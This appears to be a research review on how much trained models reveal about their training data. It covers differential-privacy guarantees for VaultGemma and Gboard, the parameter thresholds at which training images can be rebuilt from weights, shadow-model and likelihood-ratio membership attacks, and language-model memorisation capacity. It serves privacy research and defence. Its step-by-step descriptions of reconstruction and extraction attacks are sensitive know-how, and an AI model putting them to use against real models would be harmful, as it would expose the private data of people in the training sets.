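VaultGemma's guarantee of ε = 2 applies to one sequence, but a document can appear in several. Long documents span more than one sequence, and Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record, so for seven copies it weakens to ε = 14, with δ at about 2 × 10⁻⁵.

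The same applies to facts. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a private fact occurs in only one sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that was not trained on it. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally supply it. Someone whose address appears on a hundred web pages gets little formal protection. Sinha and McKenna say that a per-user guarantee would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom.

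The amount of repetition a private model needs to learn something depends heavily on the set-up. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 on 30 invented facts, repeating each between 1 and 60 times per pass for 15 passes. Without noise, a pretrained copy recalled even the facts that appeared once per pass. When trained with DP at ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even after 900 exposures. These thresholds may not hold for a run like VaultGemma's, because the experiment used so few facts, but they show that DP can suppress harmless knowledge along with secrets.

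In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four models with one to two billion parameters. Each secret appeared between 1 and 50 times. The attacker had the text that came before a secret and tried to make the model produce the secret.

Noor and colleagues extracted at least half of the secrets that appeared ten times in the training data from Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B when these models were trained without differential privacy. Gemma 3 1B reached that level only when secrets appeared 50 times, so size alone did not determine the risk. Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed extraction in some models but did not reliably prevent it. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, the researchers extracted no secrets from any model, even those that appeared 50 times.

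The theorem can't explain all of that protection, since its limit for a secret that appears in 50 records is ε = 250. A stronger attack might still have recovered something.

VaultGemma stayed below the halfway mark even with non-private fine-tuning. Its formal guarantee covers only the pretraining data, so the guarantee doesn't explain this result. The model may learn new details more slowly.

### Larger models since VaultGemma

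No larger language model trained privately from scratch seems to have appeared since VaultGemma. Google's *vaultgemma-1b* model card described it as the largest open model of its kind at release. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits the same team with the first such model at a billion parameters. In June 2026, Google was still using VaultGemma as its main example in a conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026). Companies may have larger models that they haven't announced.

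Researchers have also privately fine-tuned larger models. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned the six-billion-parameter GPT-J using low-rank adapters. On AI topics that were new to the model, fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%, while private fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it only to 33.8%. At ε = 8, the share was 31.6%, no better than before fine-tuning. The size of the frozen model did not help it learn these facts privately.

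### Gboard's small models

Google also trains private models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, which are at least a hundred times smaller than VaultGemma. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system that has so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters. The system's guarantee is broader than VaultGemma's in one respect, since it covers everything a device contributes to a training run.

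In the old system, phones computed model updates whenever they were charging and on Wi-Fi. Phones that were often available took part more often, which increased the privacy loss. In the new system, phones upload encrypted data once, and training runs on servers with secure hardware that keeps the data hidden from the operator. Because all the data are uploaded before training starts, the software can space each phone's contributions evenly and far apart.

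After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, this cut the maximum number of times a phone took part from eight to three. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new system needed σ = 5.16, and the old one would have needed 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with ρ = 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the existing model with ρ = 0.641. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, Bun and Steinke's conversion gives ε of about 4.7 for the new model and 8.3 for the existing one.

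The improvement came from scheduling, not from a change in model size. Small models also don't necessarily train under less noise. Each Gboard round used 6,500 devices, so with σ = 5.16 and 10 million parameters, σC√p/B would be about 2.5, more than 60 times the figure for VaultGemma. This comparison is rough because Gboard's noise is correlated between rounds, so part of it cancels. The practical obstacle to larger models in this system is hardware. Daly and colleagues expect to need graphics processors inside the secure environment and faster communication between its machines.

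## How many parameters must a model have before its training data can be rebuilt from its weights?

As a rule of thumb, rebuilding a whole training set from a model's weights takes at least as many trained parameters as the training set has values. The threshold is p ≈ dn, where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training examples and d is the number of values in each example. That is about 307,000 parameters for 100 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and about 154 million for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures. Below the threshold, many different datasets fit the same weights, which is the main theoretical reason to expect small models to resist reconstruction. The evidence is a counting argument, a theorem about one simple type of model, and experiments on models trained without privacy noise, but nobody has proved that recovery always fails below the threshold.

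### Equations and unknowns

An attacker rebuilding a training set of n examples, each with d values, must solve for dn unknowns. If the attacker knows how training works, each of the model's p weights gives one equation that the unknowns must satisfy. Ten CIFAR-10 pictures have 30,720 unknowns, so if the equations were linear, a model with 20,000 weights would leave at least 10,720 of them free.

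The real equations are not linear, so the count is only a rough guide. Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, and one is still possible in principle with fewer, because a weight with unlimited precision could encode many values in its digits. For example, counting suggests that fitting n labels takes about n parameters, but Iurada and colleagues cite a proof that some networks can classify n well-separated records with not much more than √n parameters.

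### From final weights to pictures

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, turned this idea into an attack on image classifiers with two classes. It relies on what happens when training continues long after the network has learned every label:

1. The logistic loss, a common choice for two-class problems, is still slightly above zero. Larger weights reduce it further, so the weights keep growing.
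2. The loss on a record shrinks exponentially as the network becomes more confident about it. The least confident records, which are said to lie on the margin, therefore produce almost all of the remaining gradient.
3. Eventually, the weights consist almost entirely of the steps that these records caused.

For networks of a suitable form and very small training steps, earlier theorems make this precise. The weights θ approach a direction in which

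θ = λ₁y₁∇f(x₁; θ) + … + λₙyₙ∇f(xₙ; θ).

Here f(x; θ) is the network's output for record x, and ∇f is its gradient with respect to the weights. Each label yᵢ is +1 or −1, and each coefficient λᵢ is at least zero. Records away from the margin have a coefficient of zero, so they don't contribute to the equation and this attack can't recover them.

The attacker starts with at least 2n candidate pictures made of random noise, half with each label, so the attacker needs to know only an upper limit on n. An optimiser then adjusts the candidates and their coefficients until the right-hand side matches the weights. It also penalises negative coefficients and pixel values outside the valid range.

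Haim and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures for a million epochs. The network had about 4.1 million parameters, compared with 1.5 million values in the pictures. Many of the best reconstructions were slightly noisy but clearly recognisable. In *Simulating Training Dynamics to Reconstruct Training Data from Deep Neural Networks*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the number recovered at about 50 of the 500. Reconstruction got harder as the number of training pictures grew.

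The attack was also sensitive to its settings. Haim and colleagues ran it 100 times with different settings and identified the successes by comparing the output with the training images, which a real attacker couldn't do. In *Understanding Reconstruction Attacks with the Neural Tangent Kernel and Dataset Distillation* (2024), Loo, Hasani and colleagues could not reproduce the results reliably without careful tuning, and they found that over 70% of the reconstructions were poor. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to more than two classes and to other loss functions.

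### Knowing the starting weights

Loo and colleagues assume the attacker has the model's weights from both before and after training. This is realistic in federated learning or when a developer fine-tunes a public model, but an attacker is unlikely to have the random starting weights of a model trained from scratch.

The extra information makes the equation simpler. A very wide network changes so little during training that each record's gradient keeps nearly the same direction. With a squared-error loss, the total change in the weights is then a weighted sum of the records' gradients at the starting weights. Loo and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width and for records of length 1, only the true training set satisfies this equation exactly. The network no longer has to be trained for a million epochs, and every record can contribute to the sum, not only those on the margin.

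The experiments used hidden layers of 256 to 4,096 units and training sets of 20 to 500 pictures. More pictures could be recovered from wider networks, and smaller training sets were easier to recover. For 200 MNIST digits and a width of 1,024, reconstruction quality dropped sharply after about 80 pictures. That network has about 1.9 million parameters, roughly 12 times dn, the number of values in the digits, so having more than dn parameters was not enough for full recovery.

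One reason is that gradients in a network of finite width change direction during training. When Loo and colleagues kept them fixed by training a linearised network, they recovered more pictures. Tian and colleagues instead simulated the whole training run. They started from the known initial weights, trained on dummy pictures, compared the resulting weights with the real final weights, and adjusted the pictures to reduce the difference. This recovered most of the training pictures from ResNet-18, an 11-million-parameter network on which earlier methods had failed.

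### The threshold in the random features model

Neither Haim and colleagues' experiments nor an infinite-width theorem can locate a threshold. Iurada and colleagues do this for the random features model, where a fixed first layer turns each record x into a list of p features, φ(x), and training adjusts only the weights on those features. If the weights start at zero and training minimises the squared error, the final weights are a combination of the training records' feature lists:

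θ = a₁φ(x₁) + … + aₙφ(xₙ).

The model can fit every label once p reaches n. To study when the records themselves can be rebuilt, Iurada and colleagues consider n candidate records whose feature lists can be combined to produce every training record's feature list. They prove that if p is much larger than dn·log²d, then with overwhelming probability every candidate is close to some training record, meaning that the distance between them becomes negligible compared with the length of a record as d grows.

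The proof rules out blends of several records. Suppose a candidate's feature list is a combination of the training lists. When p is large, the squared coefficients of that combination must add up to about 1. Each coefficient is approximately a third or higher power of the correlation between the candidate and one training record, so it shrinks quickly as the correlation falls below 1. An equal blend of two perpendicular records has a correlation of 0.71 with each. The cubes are 0.35, and their squares add up to only 0.25, so the blend is ruled out. Only a candidate that nearly coincides with a training record meets the requirement. The errors in these approximations are of order √(dn/p), up to logarithmic factors, so the argument works only when p is well above dn.

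The theorem requires the records to be independent draws from a distribution with light tails, and all must have length √d. The number of records can grow at most in proportion to d. The first layer must apply a smooth non-linear function with both odd and even higher-order terms, because otherwise a record and its negative are indistinguishable. The popular ReLU function does not meet these requirements.

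The theorem also assumes that the attacker knows the entire space spanned by the n feature lists, which is more than the weights contain, because they are a single vector in that space. It does not rule out that several candidates copy the same record and leave others out. Iurada and colleagues rule this out only for two records, although they expect the result to hold for more.

Their experiments suggest that the weights alone are enough in practice. They trained random features models of various sizes on 50 frogs and 50 trucks from CIFAR-10, so n = 100, d = 3,072 and dn = 307,200. Starting from noise, the attack adjusted 100 candidate pictures until a combination of their feature lists reproduced the weights. The training error vanished once p passed 100, while the reconstruction error stayed high until p was around 307,000 and then fell. At ten times that threshold, or about 3.1 million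 trained parameters, all 100 reconstructions looked nearly identical to the originals, apart from occasional photographic negatives caused by the ReLU function. The attack therefore needed fewer parameters than the theorem's guarantee, which would require more than 20 million for this dataset because of its log²d factor.

The threshold also appeared with artificial data of several sizes. It hardly moved when the team penalised large weights during training, but removing weights afterwards raised the number of parameters needed. Not knowing n, the number of training pictures, was a minor obstacle. With too few candidates, the reconstructions mixed several pictures together. With 60 candidates for 50 pictures, the team recovered all 50, and the other ten candidates were duplicates. An attacker can therefore add candidates until the first duplicate appears.

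Earlier work on robustness proved that a model also needs p well above dn to fit its labels smoothly, so that small changes to an input don't change the output much. A developer who makes a model large enough to be robust in this sense may also make its training set recoverable.

### A guarantee for the attack itself

*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) removes the assumption that the attacker knows the whole feature space. It proves that in a wide enough random features model, an attacker who solves the matching problem exactly will, with high probability, have a candidate near every training record, meaning closer than the minimum distance between two training records. This standard is loose because the midpoint between two close neighbours would meet it for both.

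The required width is at least proportional to d times the fourth power of S/c, where S is the sum of the sizes of all the coefficients and c is the size of the smallest one in the true combination. A sum of n coefficients is at least n times the smallest, so the bound grows at least as fast as dn⁴. For 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, it comes to about 79 trillion parameters, even if the unspecified constants equal 1 and we ignore a logarithmic factor, whereas Iurada and colleagues' experiments succeeded with 3.1 million parameters. The theorem confirms that the weights alone can be sufficient for reconstruction, but it is little help in estimating how large a model must be.

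### What p means for an ordinary network

Iurada and colleagues also attacked networks in which all layers were trained. They matched the candidates using only the last layer's change during training, and counted only that layer's parameters. For a two-layer network trained on ten CIFAR-10 pictures, reconstruction error began to fall when the last layer had more than dn = 30,720 parameters. Residual networks (which add shortcuts between layers) and vision transformers behaved similarly.

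The whole network has far more parameters than its last layer. With ten output classes, a last layer of 30,720 parameters needs 3,072 hidden units, and the first layer then has 9.4 million parameters. The total is about 300 times dn. The team recovered 100 pictures from a network of this type whose last layer had four times dn parameters, which implies about 379 million parameters in total.

The table below compares these attacks by the total number of trained parameters, calculated from the layer sizes. Tian and colleagues' result is for their attack on a fully connected network and uses structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures.

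| What the attacker uses | Training pictures | Trained parameters (p) | p/(dn) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights only (Haim) | 500 from CIFAR-10 | 4.1 million | 2.7 | about 50 recovered |
| Starting and final weights (Loo) | 200 from MNIST | 1.9 million | 12 | good quality for about 80 |
| Simulated training (Tian) | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 4.1 million | 13 | average similarity of 0.34 |
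| Random features model (Iurada) | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 3.1 million | 10 | all recovered |
| Last layer of a two-layer network (Iurada) | 100 from CIFAR-10 | 379 million | 1,200 | all recovered |

Every successful reconstruction is above p = dn, but attacks do not recover all the training data from an ordinary network only slightly above it. The last row probably overstates the size needed, because that attack leaves out most of the weights when it matches candidates. Tansley and colleagues found that using all layers helped at moderate widths, but using only the last layer worked better and ran much faster in very wide networks.

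### From 100 pictures to 50,000

ResNet-18 has about 36 times as many parameters as there are values to recover in 100 CIFAR-10 pictures. With all 50,000 pictures, there are 14 times as many values as parameters. The two counts are equal at p/d pictures, where p is the number of parameters and d is the number of values per picture. This is about 3,600 pictures for ResNet-18 and only 18 for a classifier with 55,000 parameters.

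By this measure, ordinary image classifiers are small. The private 40-layer network that reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 has 8.9 million parameters, or 6% of dn. At the common resolution of 224 by 224 pixels, ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures contain almost 200 billion values, far more than any standard classifier has parameters. The networks most clearly above the threshold are those trained or fine-tuned on a few hundred records, such as the scans from one clinic.

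The extrapolation to 50,000 pictures is long, though, since the attacks in the table used at most 500. The theorem also assumes that n grows no faster than d, while here n is about 16 times d (3,072). Iurada and colleagues expect the result to extend to larger n but haven't proved it.

### Data that fill fewer dimensions

Counting every pixel may overstate the number of unknowns. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so pictures may lie in or near a subspace with far fewer than d dimensions. Tansley and colleagues proved that if the records lie in an r-dimensional subspace, r replaces d in their width requirement. The first layer's random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so on such data the model behaves exactly like one whose records have only r values.

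The attacker still has to find the subspace, but can do so from the weights if training also changes the first layer. Each update to that layer is a sum of multiples of the training records, so the total change lies in the space the records span, unless the developer also shrinks the weights at each step. The attacker subtracts the starting weights from the final ones, finds the r strongest directions in the difference, and searches only the space those directions span.

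Tansley and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial records with 60 values each, all in a 30-dimensional subspace. The attack recovered the subspace from the first layer accurately enough to do as well as an attack given the subspace in advance. It needed a network about half as wide as a search through all 60 dimensions did, as the ratio r/d would suggest. The method also beat the full search on CIFAR-10 images.

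The last layer can be smaller partly because the first layer supplies most of the information, by specifying the subspace that contains the pictures. Any 100 pictures lie in a subspace of at most 100 dimensions, so the attacker needs only 100 × 100 = 10,000 coordinates to describe them within it. Specifying the subspace takes another 100 × 2,972 = 297,200 numbers, which brings the total to 307,200, exactly dn.

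Reconstruction requires fewer parameters in total when many records share a low-dimensional subspace, or when the attacker already knows the subspace. Suppose 300 numbers were enough to draw a recognisable version of each CIFAR-10 picture. All 50,000 pictures would then have about 16 million unknowns, including those for the subspace, instead of 154 million. ResNet-18 would still have too few parameters, but only by a third. The effective dimension of the data is therefore a safer guide than the number of pixels for approximate copies.

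### Different datasets with the same weights

Haim and colleagues could not explain why their search found real training pictures, since nothing guaranteed that the equation had only one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025) that the equation can have infinitely many solutions, even when p is above dn.

Their construction splits one record into two. In a two-layer ReLU network, each hidden unit is either active or inactive for a given record. As long as that pattern doesn't change, the gradient varies linearly with the record. A record x with coefficient λ therefore makes the same contribution to the weights as two records, x + v and x − v, each with coefficient λ/2. Conversely, two records with the same label and the same pattern can merge into one that lies between them.

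The false records can be arbitrarily far from the true ones if the training data do not span all d dimensions. At an exact solution of the equation, the first-layer weights are combinations of the training records. If a vector v is perpendicular to all the training records, adding any multiple of v to a record changes neither the input to any hidden unit nor the network's output. Such vectors exist in Haim and colleagues' experiment because its 500 pictures span at most 500 of 3,072 dimensions.

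This does not contradict the threshold for random features. That model's random first layer responds to every direction, so moving a record along v changes its features. Iurada and colleagues also fix the number of candidates and the length of each, which excludes many splits.

Refael and colleagues tested whether real attacks end up at false solutions. They trained a two-layer network on 500 random points of length 1 in 784 dimensions. The network had about twice as many parameters as the data had values. They then started the attack from candidates of different lengths. All runs matched the weights about equally well, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting length moved away from 1. In a second experiment, they added a constant to every pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures before training. After a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague features of a few pictures, and after a shift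 of 5 it recovered nothing useful.

However, the attacker in these experiments lacked very basic knowledge. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows the usual range of pixel values, and Refael and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might infer a secret shift from the model itself. An attacker could also exclude the most distant false records by searching only within the span of the first-layer weights, much as Tansley and colleagues do. Splits within that span would remain, but the pattern of active units limits how far apart the two halves can be.

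Prior knowledge may also explain why two studies disagree about longer training. Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstructions, because the weights satisfied the equation more closely. Refael and colleagues argue that it makes reconstruction less reliable, because records can then move further and still match. Haim and colleagues' attacker knew the pixel range, which ruled out distant solutions.

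For some networks, no number of parameters makes the solution unique. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same equation for two-layer networks whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power. With a power of one, the weights depend only on a weighted sum of the records. With a power of two, they depend only on a d × d matrix of weighted products between the records' values. Many datasets share the same sum or matrix, so the individual records cannot be recovered from the equation, however wide the network is.

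With a power of three or more, the equation can identify every record on the margin, but the proof again requires a very wide network. For cubes, it requires at least d(d + 1)/2 hidden units. For 32 by 32 colour pictures, that is 4.7 million units and about 14.5 billion parameters.

### Below the threshold

These theorems give conditions under which recovery is possible, but they don't show that it is impossible for smaller models. The best experimental evidence that it is impossible comes from Iurada and colleagues' random features models with p between n and dn. The attack found candidates that reproduced the weights to within numerical precision, but they were not the training pictures. Because the candidates already matched the weights, a better optimiser would not have helped, though extra knowledge about what the pictures look like might have.

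Iurada and colleagues "cautiously suspect" that recovering the entire dataset is impossible when p, the number of parameters, is far below dn, the number of values in the training data, because the weights have too few bits. A classifier with 55,000 parameters stored at 32 bits each can hold at most 1.76 million bits, or about 35 bits for each of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Those pictures take up 1.23 billion bits at 8 bits per value, so no method can exactly reproduce 50,000 arbitrary pictures of that size from the weights.

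This limit holds strictly only for exact copies of arbitrary data. A 32-bit weight can store four 8-bit pixel values, so counting bits rules out exact recovery of such data only when p < dn/4. Real pictures can be compressed, so they need fewer bits, and a recognisable likeness needs fewer still. An attacker with a good image generator would need only enough information to choose among plausible pictures.

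The limit also applies to the dataset as a whole, not to each picture. The same 1.76 million bits could hold about 70 uncompressed pictures if training stored those and ignored the rest. Loo and colleagues found that outliers are easiest to reconstruct, and Iurada and colleagues suggest that a model might memorise unusual records before p reaches dn. Shen and colleagues conjecture that an attacker could approximately recover some records when full recovery is impossible. An informed adversary, who already knows the other n − 1 records, has only d unknowns to find. For a CIFAR-10 picture, d is 3,072, well below the 55,000 equations that even this tiny classifier provides.

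## What have attacks on small and large models found?

Larger models usually leak more about their training data when the data and the training method stay the same. But developers rarely keep both the same, and parameter count alone predicts leakage poorly. An informed adversary can reconstruct a training image from a network with only 805 parameters, while many modern image networks with millions of parameters resist reconstruction from their gradients. For language models, the amount of training data per parameter predicts leakage better than parameter count does.

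### Rebuilding one picture from a classifier's weights

Balle and colleagues use one neural network to attack another. In the main experiments, their informed adversary knows the random starting weights and every training picture except the one it is trying to reconstruct.

1. Take a picture from a separate collection, add it to the known training pictures and train a classifier on the result. Repeat this with thousands of different pictures. Researchers call these practice classifiers shadow models.
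2. Train a second network, the reconstructor, to take the weights of a shadow model as input and output the picture that the attacker added.
3. Feed the weights of the real classifier into the reconstructor. Its output is the attacker's guess at the unknown picture.

The target classifiers were trained on about 10,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and the team tested the attack on 1,000 unknown pictures from each dataset. The baseline was whichever of the attacker's own pictures was closest to the target. An attack with a lower error than the baseline must have extracted information from the weights. The table gives the error as the average squared difference per pixel.

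| Dataset | Parameters | Error of the attack | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 805 | 0.0079 | 0.0232 |
| MNIST | 7,960 | 0.0089 | 0.0232 |
| MNIST | 79,420 | 0.0079 | 0.0232 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 55,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0291 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 100,000 | 0.0047 | 0.0291 |

Making the network a hundred times larger made no difference to reconstruction error on MNIST, and roughly doubling its size on CIFAR-10 lowered the error by only 4%. The conference talk *Privacy in Image Classification Models* (Balle, 2023) nevertheless listed "Reconstructions improve as target model becomes larger" among its main findings. The published errors barely support that, and they only cover networks with up to about 100,000 parameters.

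The small effect of model size fits the earlier count of equations and unknowns. The smallest MNIST network has almost 10,000 times fewer parameters than its training data have pixel values, but it still has more parameters than the 784 pixel values in the missing digit. Each training step changes the 784 incoming weights of its single hidden unit by a weighted sum of the training pictures, so an attacker who can account for all the other pictures can in principle isolate the missing one. Using 50,000 known CIFAR-10 pictures instead of 5,000 also made little difference, with an error of 0.0039.

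The attacker doesn't need all the weights. In the largest MNIST network, the 1,010 parameters of the second layer were enough for an error of 0.0124. An attacker who saw only a classifier's output scores for 200 other digits did about as well, with an error of 0.0110.

Other conditions mattered far more than size. The attack failed on both datasets when the attacker lacked the starting weights, with errors about three times the baseline. On MNIST, even five million shadow models with varied starting weights did not help. The attack also failed when the CIFAR-10 network was switched to the ReLU function. Balle and colleagues suspect this is because a ReLU unit passes on no gradient when its output is zero, so many weights never respond to the target picture.

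Longer training made reconstruction harder too. With 5,000 known CIFAR-10 pictures, the reconstruction error rose from 0.0049 after 100 epochs to 0.0201 after 250 and 0.0761 after 500. With 50,000 known pictures, the attack succeeded against a network with 40% test accuracy but failed once further training raised the accuracy to 50%. Small size therefore doesn't protect a lightly trained classifier from an informed adversary who knows the starting weights. The experiments are much weaker evidence about accurate classifiers or about attackers who know less.

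The method is also hard to extend to large networks. The CIFAR-10 reconstructor's first layer has 4,096 units, each connected to every weight of the target. This layer alone has about 225 million parameters for the 55,000-parameter classifier, and would have about 45 billion for ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters. The lack of similar results for large classifiers may be due more to the difficulty of scaling this attack than to any protection from size.

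### Over-parameterisation and membership inference

Two 2022 papers led by Jasper Tan seem to disagree about whether over-parameterised models expose their members more. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, analysed linear regression with more weights than records. Their attacker submits a record and sees the model's prediction but doesn't know the true label. (With the label, the attack would be trivial, because the model fits every training label exactly.)

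For a training record, the prediction equals the label, so it varies as much as the labels do. Its variance is about 1 + u², where u² is the variance of the label noise. For a new record, the variance depends on γ = p/n, the number of weights per record. If the records have far more features than the model uses, the paper's formula reduces to about

(1 + u²)/(γ − 1).

The two variances are equal at γ = 2, where the attacker can only guess. As γ rises above 2, predictions for new records shrink towards zero, so a large prediction becomes a sign of membership. The best attacker's advantage is the share of members correctly identified minus the share of non-members wrongly identified as members. The same formula gives an advantage of about 17 percentage points at γ = 3, 50 at γ = 11 and 80 at γ = 101. The advantage is also about 50 points at γ = 1.1, but a model with barely more weights than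 records predicts so badly that few developers would use it.

Simulations of three more complex models, including one with random ReLU features, showed the same rise. Developers often use ridge regularisation, a penalty on large weights, to combat overfitting, but it made the heavily over-parameterised linear models more vulnerable. It reduced the variance of all predictions, but in a way that made members easier to tell from non-members.

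In *A Blessing of Dimensionality in Membership Inference through Regularization*, Tan, LeJeune and colleagues (2022) widened three kinds of neural network: a two-layer classifier of shopping records, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a translation model. When they stopped training at the best validation accuracy, the wider networks were generally more accurate and more vulnerable to membership inference, which agrees with the linear theory.

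Adjusting the training time for each width reversed the result. Wider networks then made fewer errors than narrower ones with the same membership advantage, and leaked less than narrower ones with the same test error. Wide networks seem to learn general patterns even faster than they memorise individual records, so a developer who stops training early can get the general patterns with less memorisation. Wider networks also did better in a preliminary test with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10.

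A larger model trained until it performs best is therefore likely to leak more, but one whose training stops once it matches a smaller model's accuracy may leak less. Tan and colleagues don't claim that this holds for every model, and they advise against relying on early stopping alone to protect privacy.

Leakage can also vary widely within a single network. Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025), in *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on datasets with misleading patterns, including Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear against water. At a false-positive rate of about 3%, a membership-inference attack identified training examples from the most exposed minority group about ten times as often as those from a typical group. An average over the whole dataset would hide this difference.

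Leakage also depended on the task. When Zhang and colleagues merged the 62 classes of a satellite-image dataset into four, average leakage fell, although one group stayed as exposed as before. They also compared convolutional networks with transformers and found, contrary to earlier work, that the choice of architecture can change leakage on such biased data. If a small and a large model have different architectures, a difference in their leakage may therefore have little to do with size.

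### Text that language models repeat

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, reports that the share of training text a language model can reproduce grows log-linearly with model size, so each tenfold increase in parameters adds roughly the same number of percentage points. The share also grows log-linearly with the number of times a text appears in the training data and with the length of the prompt.

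The effect of size also appeared in the T5 and OPT families and in models trained on data without duplicates. The effect of duplication was less consistent across these models because their training sets had their own peculiarities.

A later study, *Shared Path* (2025), found an exception to the effect of size in multilingual models. It prompted them with 35, 85 or 135 tokens of training text and checked whether they reproduced the next 15. Larger GPT-3-style models generally memorised more. Among the mT5 models, memorisation rose from the small to the base version but was lower in the large one, perhaps because its training was less stable.

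These tests can overstate memorisation, because a model can complete a text correctly without having memorised it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sum, which a model that can do arithmetic will answer correctly whether or not the sum was in its training data. Larger models are usually better at such predictions, so part of the apparent growth in memorisation with model size could be growth in ability.

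### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris and colleagues separate memorisation from general knowledge of the language by measuring compression. If a language model assigns probability P to a text, an ideal code based on that model stores the text in −log₂ P bits. They compare this length for the trained model with the length for a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. If a sentence takes 200 bits with the reference model and 120 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 80 bits about that sentence.

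To find the maximum a model can store, researchers trained transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704 bits. The models memorised small datasets completely. As the data grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at a limit roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

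That limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter for models in the GPT family. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 35,700 of the random sequences. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not store training data.

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimated the capacity of another transformer family for random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, though capacity again grew almost linearly with model size. Both figures measure what training achieved, so a better training method might store more.

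Even 3.6 bits per parameter is very little compared with modern datasets. At that rate, Meta's Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its training data had 15 trillion tokens and took up about 7 terabytes, so the model could store about 0.05% of it, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It can't have memorised most of its data word for word. But 3.6 gigabytes would hold about 6,000 novels of 600 kilobytes each, so the limit doesn't protect any particular text.

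Morris and colleagues used the ratio of a model's capacity to the size of its training data to predict how well a simple form of membership inference works. The attack calls a text a member if the model's loss on it is below a cut-off. They measured success with the F1 score, and in this test guessing scores 0.5. They fitted a curve to small models and tested it on two GPT-2 models, choosing the number of 64-token training sequences so that the curve predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. The first column of the table is the model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of sequences.

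| Capacity per sequence | Predicted F1 | F1 with 124 million parameters | F1 with 1.56 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The two models scored similarly in each row because the larger one, more than twelve times the size of the smaller, had proportionally more data. In the last row, the smaller model trained on 1.5 million sequences and the larger one on 18.9 million. If the smaller model had also trained on 18.9 million, it would have had only about 24 bits per sequence, and the formula would have predicted results close to guessing.

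### Membership inference on models of up to a billion parameters

A cut-off on the loss is a weak attack, since some texts are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen them. In the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), the attacker corrects for this by training many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and recording each one's loss on that text. The attacker then checks which group the target model's loss fits better.

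For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models to run this attack. They trained GPT-2 designs on web text from the C4 dataset and used 128 reference models for each attack in the main experiments. In the first comparison of sizes, they trained each model for one pass over its data, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member.

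| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The largest model leaked less than the one with 85 million parameters, and leakage did not rise or fall steadily with model size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results, since data and parameters grew in proportion. They suggest that small differences between training runs may have changed some predictions, and that a different rule for choosing how much data to use might give steadier results.

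A second experiment used the same 8.3 million texts for every model and was repeated with 16 random seeds. This time, the share of members that the attack identified at a given false-positive rate rose steadily with model size. Together, the two experiments show that more parameters increase leakage if the dataset stays fixed, but that a developer can cancel the increase by adding data at the same time.

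Successful membership inference did not mean that an attacker could extract the text. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in the 140-million-parameter model's training set, 713 were. The team gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even for the training text that was easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

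Morris and colleagues also found that membership inference was easier than extraction. In some of their models, membership inference had an F1 score of 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero. So even if attackers can identify which records a large model was trained on, they may not be able to extract the content of those records.

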